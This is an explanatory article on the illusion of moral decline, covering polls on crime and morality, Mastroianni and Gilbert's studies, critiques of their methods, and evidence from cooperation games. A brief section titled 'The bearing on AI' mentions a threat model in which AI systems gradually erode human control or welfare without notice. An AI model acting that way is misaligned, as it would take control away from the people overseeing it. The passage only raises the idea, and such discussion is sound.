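# Illusory decline: why people believe that morality and society are getting worse

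## What an illusion of decline is

An illusion of decline, or illusory decline, occurs when people believe that something has gotten worse although it has stayed the same or improved. Criminologists have long known this pattern from public beliefs about crime, and psychologists have more recently looked for it in beliefs about morality. When interviewers ask whether people are less kind and honest than they used to be, most respondents say yes, and they have said so for as long as anyone has asked. But when interviewers ask how kind and honest people are now, the answers hardly change from one decade to the next. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) compared these two sets of answers in *The illusion of moral decline* and concluded that the decline is very probably imaginary. If morals had declined in every decade, people's ratings of one another should have fallen too.

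### Levels, changes and beliefs about changes

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from failing to distinguish how things are, how they have changed, and how people think they have changed. The claim that crime is getting worse can be false in a city where crime is terrible, because it describes a change rather than a level. A poll in which 70% of people say that crime is getting worse shows only what those people think. A decline can be illusory even in a dishonest and violent society, if that society was just as dishonest and violent fifty years ago.

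Crossing the real change with the perceived one gives four cases.

| | People think it got worse | People do not think it got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **It got worse** | Noticed decline. Murders in the United States jumped in 2020, and more Americans said that crime was up. | **Unnoticed decline.** Traffic thickens over many years, and drivers who have grown used to it see nothing new. |
| **It did not get worse** | **Illusory decline.** US crime fell in nearly every year from 2005 to 2024, while most Americans said it was rising. | No decline, and none perceived. Americans treat people with disabilities better than they once did, and about half of Americans say so. |

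The two crime examples come from *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026), a study for the Council on Criminal Justice, an American research organisation. It compares crime rates with the answers to a question that the polling company Gallup has asked Americans in most years since 1989, which is whether there is more or less crime in the country than a year ago. From 2005 to 2024 an average of about 69% answered "more", although crime fell almost throughout that period. But the public did recognise a sudden shock in 2020, when the homicide rate rose by 31% and opinion about national crime moved with it.

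The bottom right-hand case shows that people don't answer "worse" to everything. In the polls that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected, 51% of respondents said that the treatment of people with physical disabilities had improved, and 59% said the same of the treatment of African Americans.

Unnoticed decline, a real worsening that people fail to perceive, is the hardest of the four to document because nobody complains about it. The traffic example adapts a hypothetical case from Mastroianni and Gilbert: residents of Los Angeles in 1942 and in 2022 might both describe the traffic as "heavy", but it would be a mistake to infer that traffic had not grown. One way this happens is that people take the conditions they first knew as normal, which ecologists call shifting baseline syndrome. The crime data contain something close to a real example. Between 2019 and 2020, the national homicide rate jumped,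 but the share of Americans who said that crime was rising in their own area fell from 43% to 38%. The example is weak because the question covered all crime, of which murder is a tiny part, and a national rate is a poor guide to what happened in any one area.

False alarms and misses are therefore separate errors. A person can make both at once about different things, and being prone to false alarms does not make misses less likely.

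The table also treats people as a single group, although they don't all share the illusion. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates that violent crime fell by 9.3% from 2024 to 2025. By November 2026, 46% of Americans still said that national crime had risen over the past year, the lowest share since 2001, according to *Americans' Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* by the crime analyst Asher (2026).

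### Two kinds of survey question

A comparison question is a survey question that asks people whether things are better or worse now than in the past. Examples are Gallup's crime question and the question of whether society has become more or less honest over the last few decades. A current rating is a survey answer about how things are now, which researchers can compare with answers to the same question from other years. People give current ratings when asked whether they were treated with respect all day yesterday or whether most people try to be helpful.

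Exposing an illusion of decline requires both kinds of question, or a comparison question together with some outside measure. If 80% of respondents say that people have become less honest, they may be right, and their answers alone can't show that they are wrong. If respondents only rate the present, and their ratings stay flat over time, they haven't claimed that anything declined, so there is no such claim to be mistaken about.

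The change people perceive differs from the change in current ratings only when people rate the past differently in retrospect. Suppose that in 2010 people gave their contemporaries an average rating of *r*₁ for kindness, and that in 2020 people gave theirs an average of *r*₂ on the same scale. The change in current ratings is *r*₂ − *r*₁. If the people of 2020 also gave the people of 2010 an average rating of *m*₁, the change they perceive is *r*₂ − *m*₁. Subtracting the first change from the second leaves *r*₁ − *m*₁, the rating 2010 received at the time minus the rating it received ten years later. With invented ratings out of seven, if *r*₁ and *r*₂ are both 4.5 and *m*₁ is 5, current ratings have not changed, but the people of 2020 perceive a fall of half a point.

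Since 2002, Gallup (2026) has asked Americans in the same poll to rate the current state of the country's moral values and to say whether those values are getting better or worse. Each time, between 64% and 83% said they were getting worse. Yet the share who rated the current state as "poor" was 40% in 2002 and 40% again in 2020. A small yearly decline might not show up on a four-point scale (excellent, good, only fair, poor) for a while, but it is unlikely to have gone undetected for eighteen years.

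However, the match depends partly on which years are compared, since "poor" was at 49% in 2018. After 2020 the rating got worse, with "poor" reaching 56% in May 2026, the highest in the series. For those last six years the answers to the two questions agree, so comparing them reveals no illusion.

Party politics also affects the answers. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low* reports that 97% of Republicans said in 2023 that moral values were getting worse. In 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, 39% said so, and a year later 67% did. The conduct of ordinary Americans is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time. Answers about crime show the same pattern. Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) notes that people are generally less likely to report an increase when their own party holds the presidency. Part of the recent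 improvement in beliefs about crime therefore comes from the change of president rather than the fall in crime. According to Asher, the share of Republicans who said that crime was rising dropped from 90% to 35% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats who said so rose from 29% to 45%, even though crime was falling for everybody.

An outside measure avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the times. For crime, police forces count the offences they record, and a national survey asks people about the crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported. Both measures show a long fall. Lopez and Graham put the rate of violent victimisation in 2024 at about a third of its 1993 level. Nobody has kept a similar count of kind acts, such as helping a neighbour mend a fence, so research on everyday morality has to rely on current ratings,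 despite their weaknesses.

The main weakness is the one in the traffic example. If people's standards fall along with their neighbours' behaviour, a rating of 4.5 in 2020 describes worse conduct than a rating of 4.5 in 2010, and the ratings don't show a real decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of their items concern specific acts, such as whether the respondent has let a stranger go ahead in line during the past year, and that the meanings of "stranger" and "line" can scarcely have changed. This is a good reply for those items, but it doesn't apply to a rating like Gallup's, where each respondent decides what counts as "poor".

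Current ratings can show a decline, at least in what people think of each other. The share of Americans who agreed that "most people can be trusted" fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, according to Hernandez Ramones, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) of the Pew Research Center, and it was still 34% in 2023–24.

### Declinism, rosy retrospection and nostalgia

Writers on decline often use "declinism", "rosy retrospection" and "nostalgia" interchangeably. Declinism is the belief that a society is getting worse, rosy retrospection is the mistake of remembering the past as better than it seemed at the time, and nostalgia is a feeling of longing for the past.

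Declinism is the general belief that one's society is getting worse. The belief can be true, for example when a state is collapsing. Psychologists measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "Things used to be better in the good old days", along with statements that society is steadily improving, which are scored in reverse.

Rosy retrospection means remembering an experience as better than one rated it while it was happening. Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Adjustments in the evaluation of events*, studied people before, during and after a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday and a three-week bicycle tour of California. Participants expected the events to be better than they rated them at the time, and within days afterwards they remembered them as better too. As with *r*₁ and *m*₁ above, this improvement could be detected only because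 participants had also rated the events as they happened. But they were judging their own holidays, and further steps are needed to explain a belief about the whole of society. A person can have rosy memories without believing that society is declining.

Nostalgia is an affectionate feeling for the past, usually with some sadness in it, and it need not involve any error. A woman can miss the street she grew up in and still know that the houses were cold and the air was filthy. Feng, Wildschut and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Paths to the Self*, tested whether nostalgia and belief in decline go together. They gave 810 Chinese adults a declinism scale and one of three standard nostalgia questionnaires. Nostalgic people were no more declinist than anyone else on two of the questionnaires, but they were on the third. That overlap came mainly from two items, one about wistful affection for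 the past and one about longing to return to a former time of life. Unlike fondness for the past, wanting to return to it seems to involve some judgement that the present is worse.

In a second experiment, with 360 people, prompting participants to feel nostalgic raised their reported drive to improve themselves, while prompting declinist thoughts lowered it. Both samples were Chinese, so it is unclear how far this distinction between nostalgia and declinism holds elsewhere.

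### What "morality" covers

Most of this research uses "morality" in a narrow sense, to mean how ordinary people treat each other day to day, and above all whether they are kind, honest and respectful. In their own experiments, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were. When they gathered old polls, they kept only questions about qualities that a wide range of Americans regard as moral. They excluded questions about men holding doors for women, because the moral meaning of the gesture has changed, and about churchgoing, because Americans disagree about whether it is a moral matter. They also excluded questions about particular groups, such as Evangelicals or the Wisconsin legislature.

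There is some evidence that the narrow sense is also the popular one. Brenan and Willcoxon's *Record-High 50% of Americans Rate U.S. Moral Values as 'Poor'* reports that when Gallup asked Americans in 2022 what was wrong with the country's moral values, the most common answer was a lack of consideration for others.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the choice assumes its own conclusion. In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* he went through the hundred or so American polls behind the finding of stability and counted none about sex, marriage, drugs, patriotism, hard work or religion. The parents of someone born in 1940 might have taught them that morality meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage. By Alexander's figures, church membership has since fallen from 75% to 50%, and the rate of premarital sex has risen from 20% to 75%. By those standards morality has declined,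 and a person who says so has noticed a real change. On this view, each generation judges the present by the morals it grew up with, and sees a decline without misremembering the past.

The reason for the narrow definition is that a test of whether morality has fallen needs qualities that nearly everybody wants more of. Otherwise, a dispute about the trend becomes a dispute about what is good. But a finding about kindness and honesty cannot refute a complaint about empty churches. Alexander views the research more favorably where it sticks to words like "honest" and "kind", and that seems the right way to read it. The same complaint can belong in the table's illusory cell for one quality and in its noticed cell for another, so anyone who claims an illusion has to say which quality supposedly held steady.

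### The bearing on AI

Polls seem to show that people are quick to see decline where there is none. Some researchers warn of a slow AI failure, in which AI systems gradually erode human control or welfare without any single obvious catastrophe, and nobody notices until it is too late to fix. It is not clear why people who see false declines would overlook a real one on such a large scale.

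## How widely people say morality is getting worse

American pollsters have been asking since at least 1949 whether people are becoming less honest, less helpful or less moral. For the first study in their paper, Mastroianni and Gilbert found 177 such questions in separate archives. Pollsters had put them to representative samples of Americans between 1949 and 2019, with 220,772 respondents in all.

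A majority of respondents reported moral decline on 149 of the 177 questions (84%). This is a share of questions, so it doesn't mean that 84% of Americans saw a decline. A search for polls from other countries produced 58 more questions, which 354,120 people in 59 nations answered between 1996 and 2007. A majority reported decline on 50 of these (86%).

### Whether the belief has become more common

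Mastroianni and Gilbert fitted a straight line to the American answers to see whether the share reporting moral decline had changed. The share rose by 0.07 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that Americans have reported moral decline at the same rate for as long as researchers have asked about it.

The margin of error allows for a larger trend than this suggests. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.24 points a year, so over seventy years the share could have changed by anywhere from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 17. A second, Bayesian test favoured "no trend" over "some trend" by about 25 to 1, but this ratio depends on how large a trend the analyst considered likely beforehand.

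Putting so many different questions on one line is also a problem. Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026), a public opinion blog post, points out that the 177 results come from more than 70 distinct questions. One asked whether people were more or less willing to help their neighbours than twenty-five years earlier, and another asked whether crime had increased in the last eight years. If the questions pollsters happened to ask in later decades drew milder answers, the combined line could hide growing pessimism. Comparing only answers to the same question over time avoids this problem.

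The blogger could not do this for the whole collection, because the data belong to the polling archives, but traced two questions that pollsters had asked many times. Satisfaction with the country's direction "in terms of morals and ethics" fell clearly over time. Answers to Gallup's question about whether moral values are getting better or worse showed no clear trend. Falling satisfaction is only indirect evidence, since someone who already believes that morals are declining can become unhappier about it without changing that belief. Still, the evidence that most people hold this belief is much stronger than the evidence that it has stayed equally common for seventy years.

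### How much decline people see

Old polls record whether people think morality has declined, but not by how much. Many also have vague questions. Some refer to "moral values" without specifying which, some refer to "the past" without specifying when, and one is about whether the country's moral climate is going in the right direction or has "gotten off on the wrong track". In 2020 Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore ran three studies in which Americans recruited online rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a seven-point scale from "not very" to "very".

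In the first of these, 698 people gave an average rating of 4.91 to people in 2000, 4.76 to people in 2010 and 4.39 to people in 2020. Two repeats of the study produced the same pattern. In the second, 148 respondents rated people in every second year from 2010 to 2020, and the average fell from 4.66 to 4.28. Their ratings fell even between 2016 and 2020, but that drop was barely significant and stopped being significant when the researchers put back the people they had excluded for careless or inconsistent answers.

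The third study in "The Illusion of Moral Decline" recruited people aged 18 to 69, with 347 in the final sample. On average, they rated the morality of people in the respondent's birth year at 5.20, in the year the respondent turned 20 at 4.89, and in 2020 at 4.28. *Replication of "The Illusion of Moral Decline" by Mastroianni & Gilbert* (Anderson, 2025), a small study of 86 Americans, found a fall of 1.08 points since birth, close to the original 0.92.

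Nobody remembers how kind strangers were in the year they were born, so the 5.20 must be largely guesswork, and the instructions invited people to guess if they were unsure. Asking the same person to rate several different years may also encourage them to supply a trend. That could exaggerate the fall, but it doesn't explain why respondents chose a fall rather than a rise.

Respondents gave people in 2020 a score of 4.28, slightly to the kind and honest side of the scale's midpoint of 4. The typical respondent thought that people were fairly decent but had been more so in the past.

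### Age and politics

Older people in the birth-year study reported more decline than younger people, but they were also describing more years. When Mastroianni and Gilbert divided each person's perceived fall by that person's age, the yearly rate did not differ between old and young. The average fall was 0.92 points and the average age was about 43, which works out at roughly 0.02 points a year. At that rate, a 25-year-old would report a fall of about half a point and a 60-year-old a fall of about 1.3 points.

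If this is right, the age difference should disappear when everyone rates the same years. It did in the study that covered 2000 to 2020. But in a later study by the same researchers, 283 people compared 2005 with 2020, and older participants perceived more decline. The evidence on age is a little mixed, though young people clearly share the belief.

Conservatives saw more decline than liberals in two of the three rating studies, and the other showed no detectable difference. Liberals also saw decline, by an average of 0.35 points in the study that went back to 2000 (0.52 for the whole sample) and 0.80 points in the birth-year study (0.92 for the whole sample). The president at the time was a Republican, so opposition to the party in power does not fully explain why conservatives saw decline.

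### People getting worse, or worse people

An office can become ruder because its staff become ruder, or because polite colleagues retire and the firm hires rude ones. Mastroianni and Gilbert call the first process personal change and the second interpersonal replacement. In their third study, they asked which process people have in mind when they say that morality has declined.

The 319 participants first rated people in general, giving them 4.89 for 2005 and 4.35 for 2020. They then rated four narrower groups. To measure personal change, the researchers took the 2020 rating of people aged 35 to 95 and subtracted the 2005 rating of the same people, who were then 20 to 80. To measure replacement, they took the 2020 rating of people aged 20 to 35, most of whom had not been adults in 2005, and subtracted the 2005 rating of people aged 80 to 95, many of whom had since died.

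Both measures predicted how much overall decline a participant saw. Each extra point of perceived personal change went with 0.50 more points of overall decline, and each extra point of perceived replacement went with 0.17 more. Most adults in 2020 were already adults in 2005, so a change in that group should move the overall average more than a difference between the newcomers and the people they replaced. The larger number for personal change therefore doesn't mean that people blame it three times as much as replacement.

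The replacement measure has a weakness because it compares young adults with very old ones. Someone who thinks people in their twenties have always been less considerate than people in their eighties would appear to see replacement, even if they don't think today's young are worse than earlier generations were at the same age. The result for personal change does not have this problem. Respondents also think that the same individuals have become less kind, which suggests that complaints about moral decline are not only about the young.

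### Whether people mean it

Some of the evidence suggests that people have thought about whether morals are declining, and don't just agree as they would agree that the weather has been awful. Respondents made exceptions where there has been obvious social progress. Majorities said that the treatment of African Americans and of people with physical disabilities had improved, and 50% said the same about gay people. If respondents had just been in a general bad mood, they would have answered these questions more negatively too.

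Respondents were also more likely to report decline over longer periods than over shorter ones, as they should be if they believe in a steady fall. This finding is fairly weak, because only about 45 of the 177 questions specified a period. The pattern also seems not to hold for periods of a century or more. In late 2022, the polling company YouGov asked Americans to compare the present with five earlier dates. More of them said that society had become less moral over the past 10 or 50 years than over the past 100, 200 or 250 years.

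In a test that Mastroianni describes in his newsletter, *Experimental History*, he and Gilbert also offered people a bonus for correctly estimating how cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma had changed over time. In this game, two players separately decide whether to cooperate. Each earns more by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Researchers have run such games for decades, and cooperation rose by about 10 percentage points between 1956 and 2017. Participants learned how the game works and that the researchers knew the true trend. On average, they guessed that cooperation had fallen by 10 points.

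People don't seem to report decline just to sound wise or to vent, since doing so in this test cost them money. But a laboratory game with strangers is very different from everyday kindness, and the test shows only that people's honest guesses about this one behaviour were wrong in the same direction.

### Evidence from outside the United States

The evidence from other countries is limited, even though it covers 59 nations. It spans only eleven years and ends in 2007. Mastroianni and Gilbert also accepted unrepresentative samples for these countries, which they did not do for the United States, and all the participants in their own rating studies were American. Nobody has shown with the rating scale from those studies whether people in Kenya or Japan perceive a decline, or how large a decline they perceive.

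The broadest international evidence comes from surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in 40 nations in 2002 and 2006. In every nation, a majority called moral decline at least a "moderately big problem". But the question was worded as if morals were declining, so a respondent who thinks that morals are bad and always have been might give the same answer as one who thinks they are getting worse.

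### The latest polls

Newer polls cover both beliefs about change and views of the present, which news reports often conflate. Gallup and YouGov have asked Americans both kinds of question. YouGov's *Most Americans say public behavior has gotten worse* reports how people compare public behavior now with ten years ago. The Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports how people rate the morality and ethics of others in their country today.

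| Poll | Subject | Asks about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | Direction of US moral values | Change | 80% "getting worse" |
| Gallup, May 2026 | State of US moral values | Present | 56% "poor" |
| YouGov, late 2022 | Direction of US moral values | Change | 57% weakening |
| YouGov, late 2022 | State of US moral values | Present | 53% weak or very weak |
| YouGov, undated | Public behaviour compared with ten years ago | Change | 74% worse |
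| Evans and colleagues, 2025 | Morality of people in one's own country | Present | 53% of Americans say "bad" |

The 80% in Gallup's latest poll is up 14 points in a year, but the figure has risen and fallen since 2002. It was 67% in 2002, 82% in 2007, 69% in 2011 and 83% in 2023, and the 26 readings average 74%. Age makes little difference, with 81% of people under 35 saying that moral values were getting worse, compared with 77% of people aged 55 and over. Party matters more. Democrats are now more pessimistic than Republicans, at 87% against 67%, though Gallup notes that Republicans were more pessimistic for most of the period since 2002.

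Gallup's wording probably raises the share of people who say morality is getting worse. Interviewers offer only "getting better" and "getting worse", and they record "the same" only when a respondent volunteers it, as 4% did in 2026. In May 2022, 78% of Gallup's respondents said "getting worse", while 57% of YouGov's said "weakening" later that year. The two companies also recruit respondents differently, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, a single percentage is a poor measure of how many people believe in moral decline.

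Evans and colleagues surveyed 3,605 people in the United States and 28,333 in the other 24 countries in early 2025. The United States was the only country where more people rated their fellow citizens' morals as bad than as good. Pew Research Center's *Views of other people and views about political reform* lists results for twenty of the countries, including 92% answering "good" in Canada and Indonesia, 83% in Japan, 55% in France and 51% in Turkey. As with Gallup's questions, politics affects the answers. In more than half of the 25 countries, people who did not support the governing party were especially likely to call their fellow citizens immoral.

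These favourable ratings do not test the older finding that people abroad believe in moral decline, because respondents did not say whether they thought their compatriots had changed. Pew had never asked for such ratings before, so they show no trend either.

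## Whether everyday morality has actually fallen

People who say that others have become less kind and honest could be right. To check, Mastroianni and Gilbert searched the polling archives again, this time for questions that pollsters had repeated over the years asking people to rate morality at the time of the poll.

### What the repeated questions show

The search produced 107 questions, which 4,483,136 Americans answered between 1965 and 2020. Pollsters had asked each one at least twice, at least ten years apart, and most recently in 2010 or later. Some are about people in general, such as whether they mostly try to be helpful or mostly look out for themselves. Others are about the respondent's own life, such as whether they carried a stranger's shopping in the past year, or whether anyone mugged them.

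Mastroianni and Gilbert measured how much of the variation in people's answers to each question was associated with the survey year. On average it was less than 0.3%, and for almost every question it was less than 1%. In 33 samples from other countries, with 7,432,736 respondents, the average was below 0.2%. Mastroianni noted in Nautilus' *Is Morality in Decline?* (2023) that every year about 90% of people say others treated them with respect the day before, and that answers about giving blood or looking after other people's pets hardly change either. He told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that none of the items showed "a meaningful change over time".

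These percentages don't show whether answers rose or fell, so 107 small declines could produce the same average as a mixture of rises and falls. Mastroianni writes in Experimental History that some answers went up a little and others went down a little. That matters more than the average, because a general decline in morality should have moved most of the answers in the same direction.

### How a large fall can look negligible

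An average can change a lot even when the year accounts for only a small percentage of the variance. In any given year some Americans trust strangers and others don't, and these differences between people are far bigger than the change from one year to the next.

Suppose that the share of people who say that most others can be trusted falls evenly from 45% to 30% over fifty years, and that pollsters question the same number of people each year. Over the whole period, 37.5% of the answers are "yes". If each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, the variance of the individual answers is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. The yearly shares are spread evenly across a range of 0.15, and the variance of an even spread is the square of its range divided by 12, which here is about 0.0019. Dividing 0.0019 by 0.234 gives 0.008, so the year explains only 0.8% of the variance in answers even though the share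 of trusting people has fallen by a third.

In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Alexander points to a trust question in Mastroianni and Gilbert's collection. The share of people who gave the trusting answer fell from about 45% to about 30% in roughly fifty years. Mastroianni and Gilbert put the variance explained at .008.

More generally, if the share saying "yes" averages *p* and falls evenly by *d*, the year explains *d*² / [12*p*(1 − *p*)] of the variance. If pollsters asked the question only at the start and the end, the 12 becomes a 4. Solving for *d* gives the size of fall that could produce each percentage of variance explained.

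| Average share saying "yes" | When pollsters asked | Fall that explains 0.3% | Fall that explains 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Evenly throughout | 9.5 points | 17.3 points |
| 50% | Start and end only | 5.5 points | 10.0 points |
| 90% | Evenly throughout | 5.7 points | 10.4 points |
| 90% | Start and end only | 3.3 points | 6.0 points |

A 9-point fall in the share of people who find others helpful would be worrying, particularly if it took only fifteen years. An average of 0.3% across questions does not rule out a fall that large on any one of them.

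The polls are good evidence against a decline as steep as the one people describe, but much weaker evidence against a gentle one. In Mastroianni and Gilbert's rating studies, respondents thought that kindness and honesty had fallen by about half a point on a seven-point scale between 2000 and 2020. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a real fall of that size would explain about 2% of the variance. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would explain about 0.9%, which is still three times the average in the archived polls.

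Mastroianni and Gilbert also ran a Bayesian test, which looks stricter but probably isn't. The analyst chooses a range of changes around zero that are too small to matter, called the region of practical equivalence, and then calculates which trends are plausible given the data. If all the plausible trends fall inside that range, the change counts as negligible, as it did for all but one of the questions.

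The researchers used the software's default band, 0.1 standard deviations on either side of zero, which is about 5 percentage points for the trust question. The paper does not specify whether the band applied to the change over the whole period or the change per year. If it applied to the whole period, the trust question should have failed, since trust fell by about 15 points. According to Alexander it passed, so the band probably applied to the change per year, as it would if the researchers entered the year as an ordinary number. In that case, the share of people giving an answer could fall 4 points a year for a decade, 40 points in all, and still count as stable, so passing the test is no evidence of stability.

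### The years and questions behind the result

Mastroianni and Gilbert have evidence from 1949 onward of people complaining about moral decline, but their ratings of current morality mostly start much later. By Alexander's count, only one of the American series goes back to the 1960s and three more to the 1970s. The great majority cover roughly 2000 to 2015. The missing years may be important, because the blogger at Just the Social Facts, who compiled a separate set of polls, concluded that Americans' view of moral conditions became more negative in the 1960s, with perhaps some further decline afterwards.

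Alexander adds that when people talk about the good old days they rarely mean the year 2000, and that fifteen years might be too short for anyone to notice even a steady decline. But people in the rating studies said they had noticed one over almost exactly this period. The recent series are a reasonable test of that belief, though they can't show whether Americans were kinder in 1955.

Conclusions about earlier years depend heavily on the four oldest series, and these are not reassuring. In the only one from the 1960s, respondents say whether there is anywhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. About 34% said yes then and about 37% say so now. Yet by Alexander's figures, there is about two and a half times as much violent crime as in the 1960s. One reason for the mismatch may be that many people moved to the suburbs when city crime rose, and feel as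 safe on a suburban street as they once did in the city centre. The answers would then stay level even though the country has become more dangerous.

Alexander also doubts that crime is a good measure of people's morals. America imprisons people at three or four times the rate of the 1960s, and people in prison can't commit crimes outside it. If people became more inclined to violence while the courts became harsher, the crime rate might not change. He compares this to a thermostat, which can keep a room at the same temperature on a freezing day by making the furnace burn more fuel.

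One of the series from the 1970s is another crime question. The other two are about social trust, and both fell, one of them by the 15 points in the example above. Trust has fallen in the United States, contrary to Mastroianni's statement to Nautilus that answers to questions about trust "don't really change over time". Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, a data essay based on the General Social Survey, puts the share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted at 46.6% in 1972 and 24.8% in 2024. A Pew Research Center poll found a higher figure, 34%, in 2023–24, so it is unclear how far trust has fallen recently, but both figures are well below the 1972 level.

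The downward trend in Mastroianni and Gilbert's two longest series on what Americans think of one another is therefore awkward for their argument. The other hundred or so series may be flat partly because they cover so little time. However, a question about trust doesn't directly measure how people behave. Someone who watches a lot of crime news may become warier even if the neighbours are as decent as ever. This is a fair defence, but anyone who dismisses the falling ratings for this reason can't rely on the flat ones either, because ratings of helpfulness or respect could also stay the same while behaviour gets worse.

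Alexander says that some of the repeated questions, asked in 2002 and 2013, were about whether Americans treated Hispanic, gay and African American people with more respect than in the past. These are comparison questions, so they don't fit the study's own criteria. Stable answers to them could also mean that people kept seeing improvement rather than no change, as they would if half of Americans said in 2002 that the treatment of gay people had improved and half said so again in 2013.

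### When the standard moves

The most serious objection is that the standard by which people judge one another may change, as in the traffic example. Longer data series and better statistics would not resolve this problem.

The invented ratings used earlier to explain the illusion, 4.5 for each year at the time and 5 for 2010 in retrospect, would also fit a real decline. Suppose that behaviour got worse and standards fell with it. People in 2020 would give their contemporaries 4.5 by the new, lower standard. They would judge the better behaviour of 2010 by the same standard and give it a 5. Because both explanations produce the same numbers, we can't tell from general ratings of kindness which one is true, however many millions of people provide them.

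People's standards can shift when the thing they are judging becomes rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range, but the share later fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people saw threats in neutral ones, and when unethical proposals for scientific research became rare, they objected to innocuous ones. The effect persisted even when participants were warned about it or paid to resist it.

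Applied to manners, this would mean that people who meet less rudeness begin to count smaller slights as rude, so their ratings could stay level while behaviour improved. But Scientific American reports that the effect also worked in reverse, with the concept of "blue" contracting when blue dots became more common. If rudeness spread, people might stop noticing the milder kinds, and level ratings would then hide a decline. The experiments give a reason to distrust level ratings, but they don't show whether behaviour has improved or worsened.

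It is also uncertain how well the finding carries over to daily life. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise cancerous blood cells, notes that rarity typically has the opposite effect, making observers less willing to report a target. It adds that feedback on each answer can change which effect appears. People don't get feedback on each judgement of a stranger's manners, and judging manners is very different from sorting dots.

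Mastroianni and Gilbert defend their findings by pointing out that most of their questions are about specific acts. This addresses the problem that people's moral standards may change over time better than any statistical test could. If fewer people let strangers go ahead of them in line, fewer should say that they did, whatever they think about morality in general.

The surveys still rely on respondents to report their own good deeds, which they may forget or exaggerate. These errors wouldn't distort the trend if they were the same size every year, but nobody knows whether they are. Opportunities to do good also change. A person who no longer carries cash gives less to people begging in the street without having become any less kind. And since most of the series start around 2000, the questions least affected by changing standards can't establish what happened in earlier decades.

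Deciding what to count as kind is even harder over very long periods. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 283*, a follow-up to his first post, Alexander gives the example of the biblical Abraham, who fed and housed any traveller who came to his door. Abraham also kept slaves, had a child with one of them, and sent mother and child into the desert. Alexander thinks that a Bronze Age Hebrew, for whom hospitality mattered most, would call Abraham kinder than a modern person, but that nearly everybody today would call him much less kind. Counting acts does not resolve this, since someone still has to decide how to weigh hospitality against owning slaves.

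Alexander nevertheless accepted in that post that most of his concerns would not apply to a paper whose claims were limited to kindness and honesty within the present generation. The meaning of "honest" has probably not changed enough over twenty years to hide a large decline.

### Cooperation in laboratory games

Psychologists and economists have some evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of other people. It comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar experiment for groups, the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the members, including those who gave nothing. Each player earns the most by giving nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone gives everything.

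In *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022) combined 511 American studies of these games from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants. They measured cooperation as the share of players who cooperated or the share of their money that players contributed. They found a slight rise in cooperation, though according to Mastroianni they had expected a decline.

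News reports give the size of this rise in different ways. Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* reports an increase from 0.38 to 0.46, adjusted for other differences between the experiments. That is 8 percentage points, slightly below the 10 that Mastroianni quotes. The news site Silicon Canals reports a 21% rise, which is the same 8 points divided by the starting level.

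The evidence that cooperation did not fall is stronger than the evidence that it rose. The *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* show that the year explained only about 2% of the differences in cooperation between samples. When the researchers did not assume a straight-line trend, one version of the model showed cooperation rising from 1968 to 1999 and then staying level until 2013. Another version, which divided the years differently, showed no significant change in any period. Neither version supports the collapse since 2000 that respondents in the rating studies thought they had seen.

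The experiments themselves changed over the years, which could have created a false trend. Public goods games became more common, and so did rules that let players punish one another. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the result. The choice of participants is harder to correct for, because 626 of the 660 samples consisted of college students. A far larger share of young Americans went to college in 2017 than in 1956, so the earliest and latest students come from rather different parts of society. Samples of other people cooperated at about the same rate as the students, but there were only 34 of them.

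China shows a similar pattern over a shorter period. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 254 studies of young adults from 1999 to 2019 and found that cooperation had risen faster than in the United States. It also cites research showing that Chinese people's trust in one another had declined. So in both countries people came to trust strangers less, while volunteers in experiments treated strangers at least as well as before. This is the best evidence that falling trust need not reflect worsening behaviour.

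How much these games reveal about ordinary life is debatable. The same Chinese study cites findings that people who cooperate in them are also more likely to give to charity, donate blood and volunteer. But people can also cooperate out of self-interest, because when players meet repeatedly, cooperating now can earn cooperation later. More intelligent people tend to cooperate more in these repeated games, so part of the rise might come from students understanding the game better. Even so, if ordinary decency had collapsed, sixty years of experiments on how people treat strangers would probably show some sign of it.

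### Violence, helping and honesty

Drawing on the psychologist Steven Pinker's work, Mastroianni and Gilbert also argue that conquest, slavery, murder and rape have all decreased over the last few centuries, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of years of steady moral decline. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people have been getting worse since ancient Rome, but it is less useful against someone who thinks the decline began in 1960.

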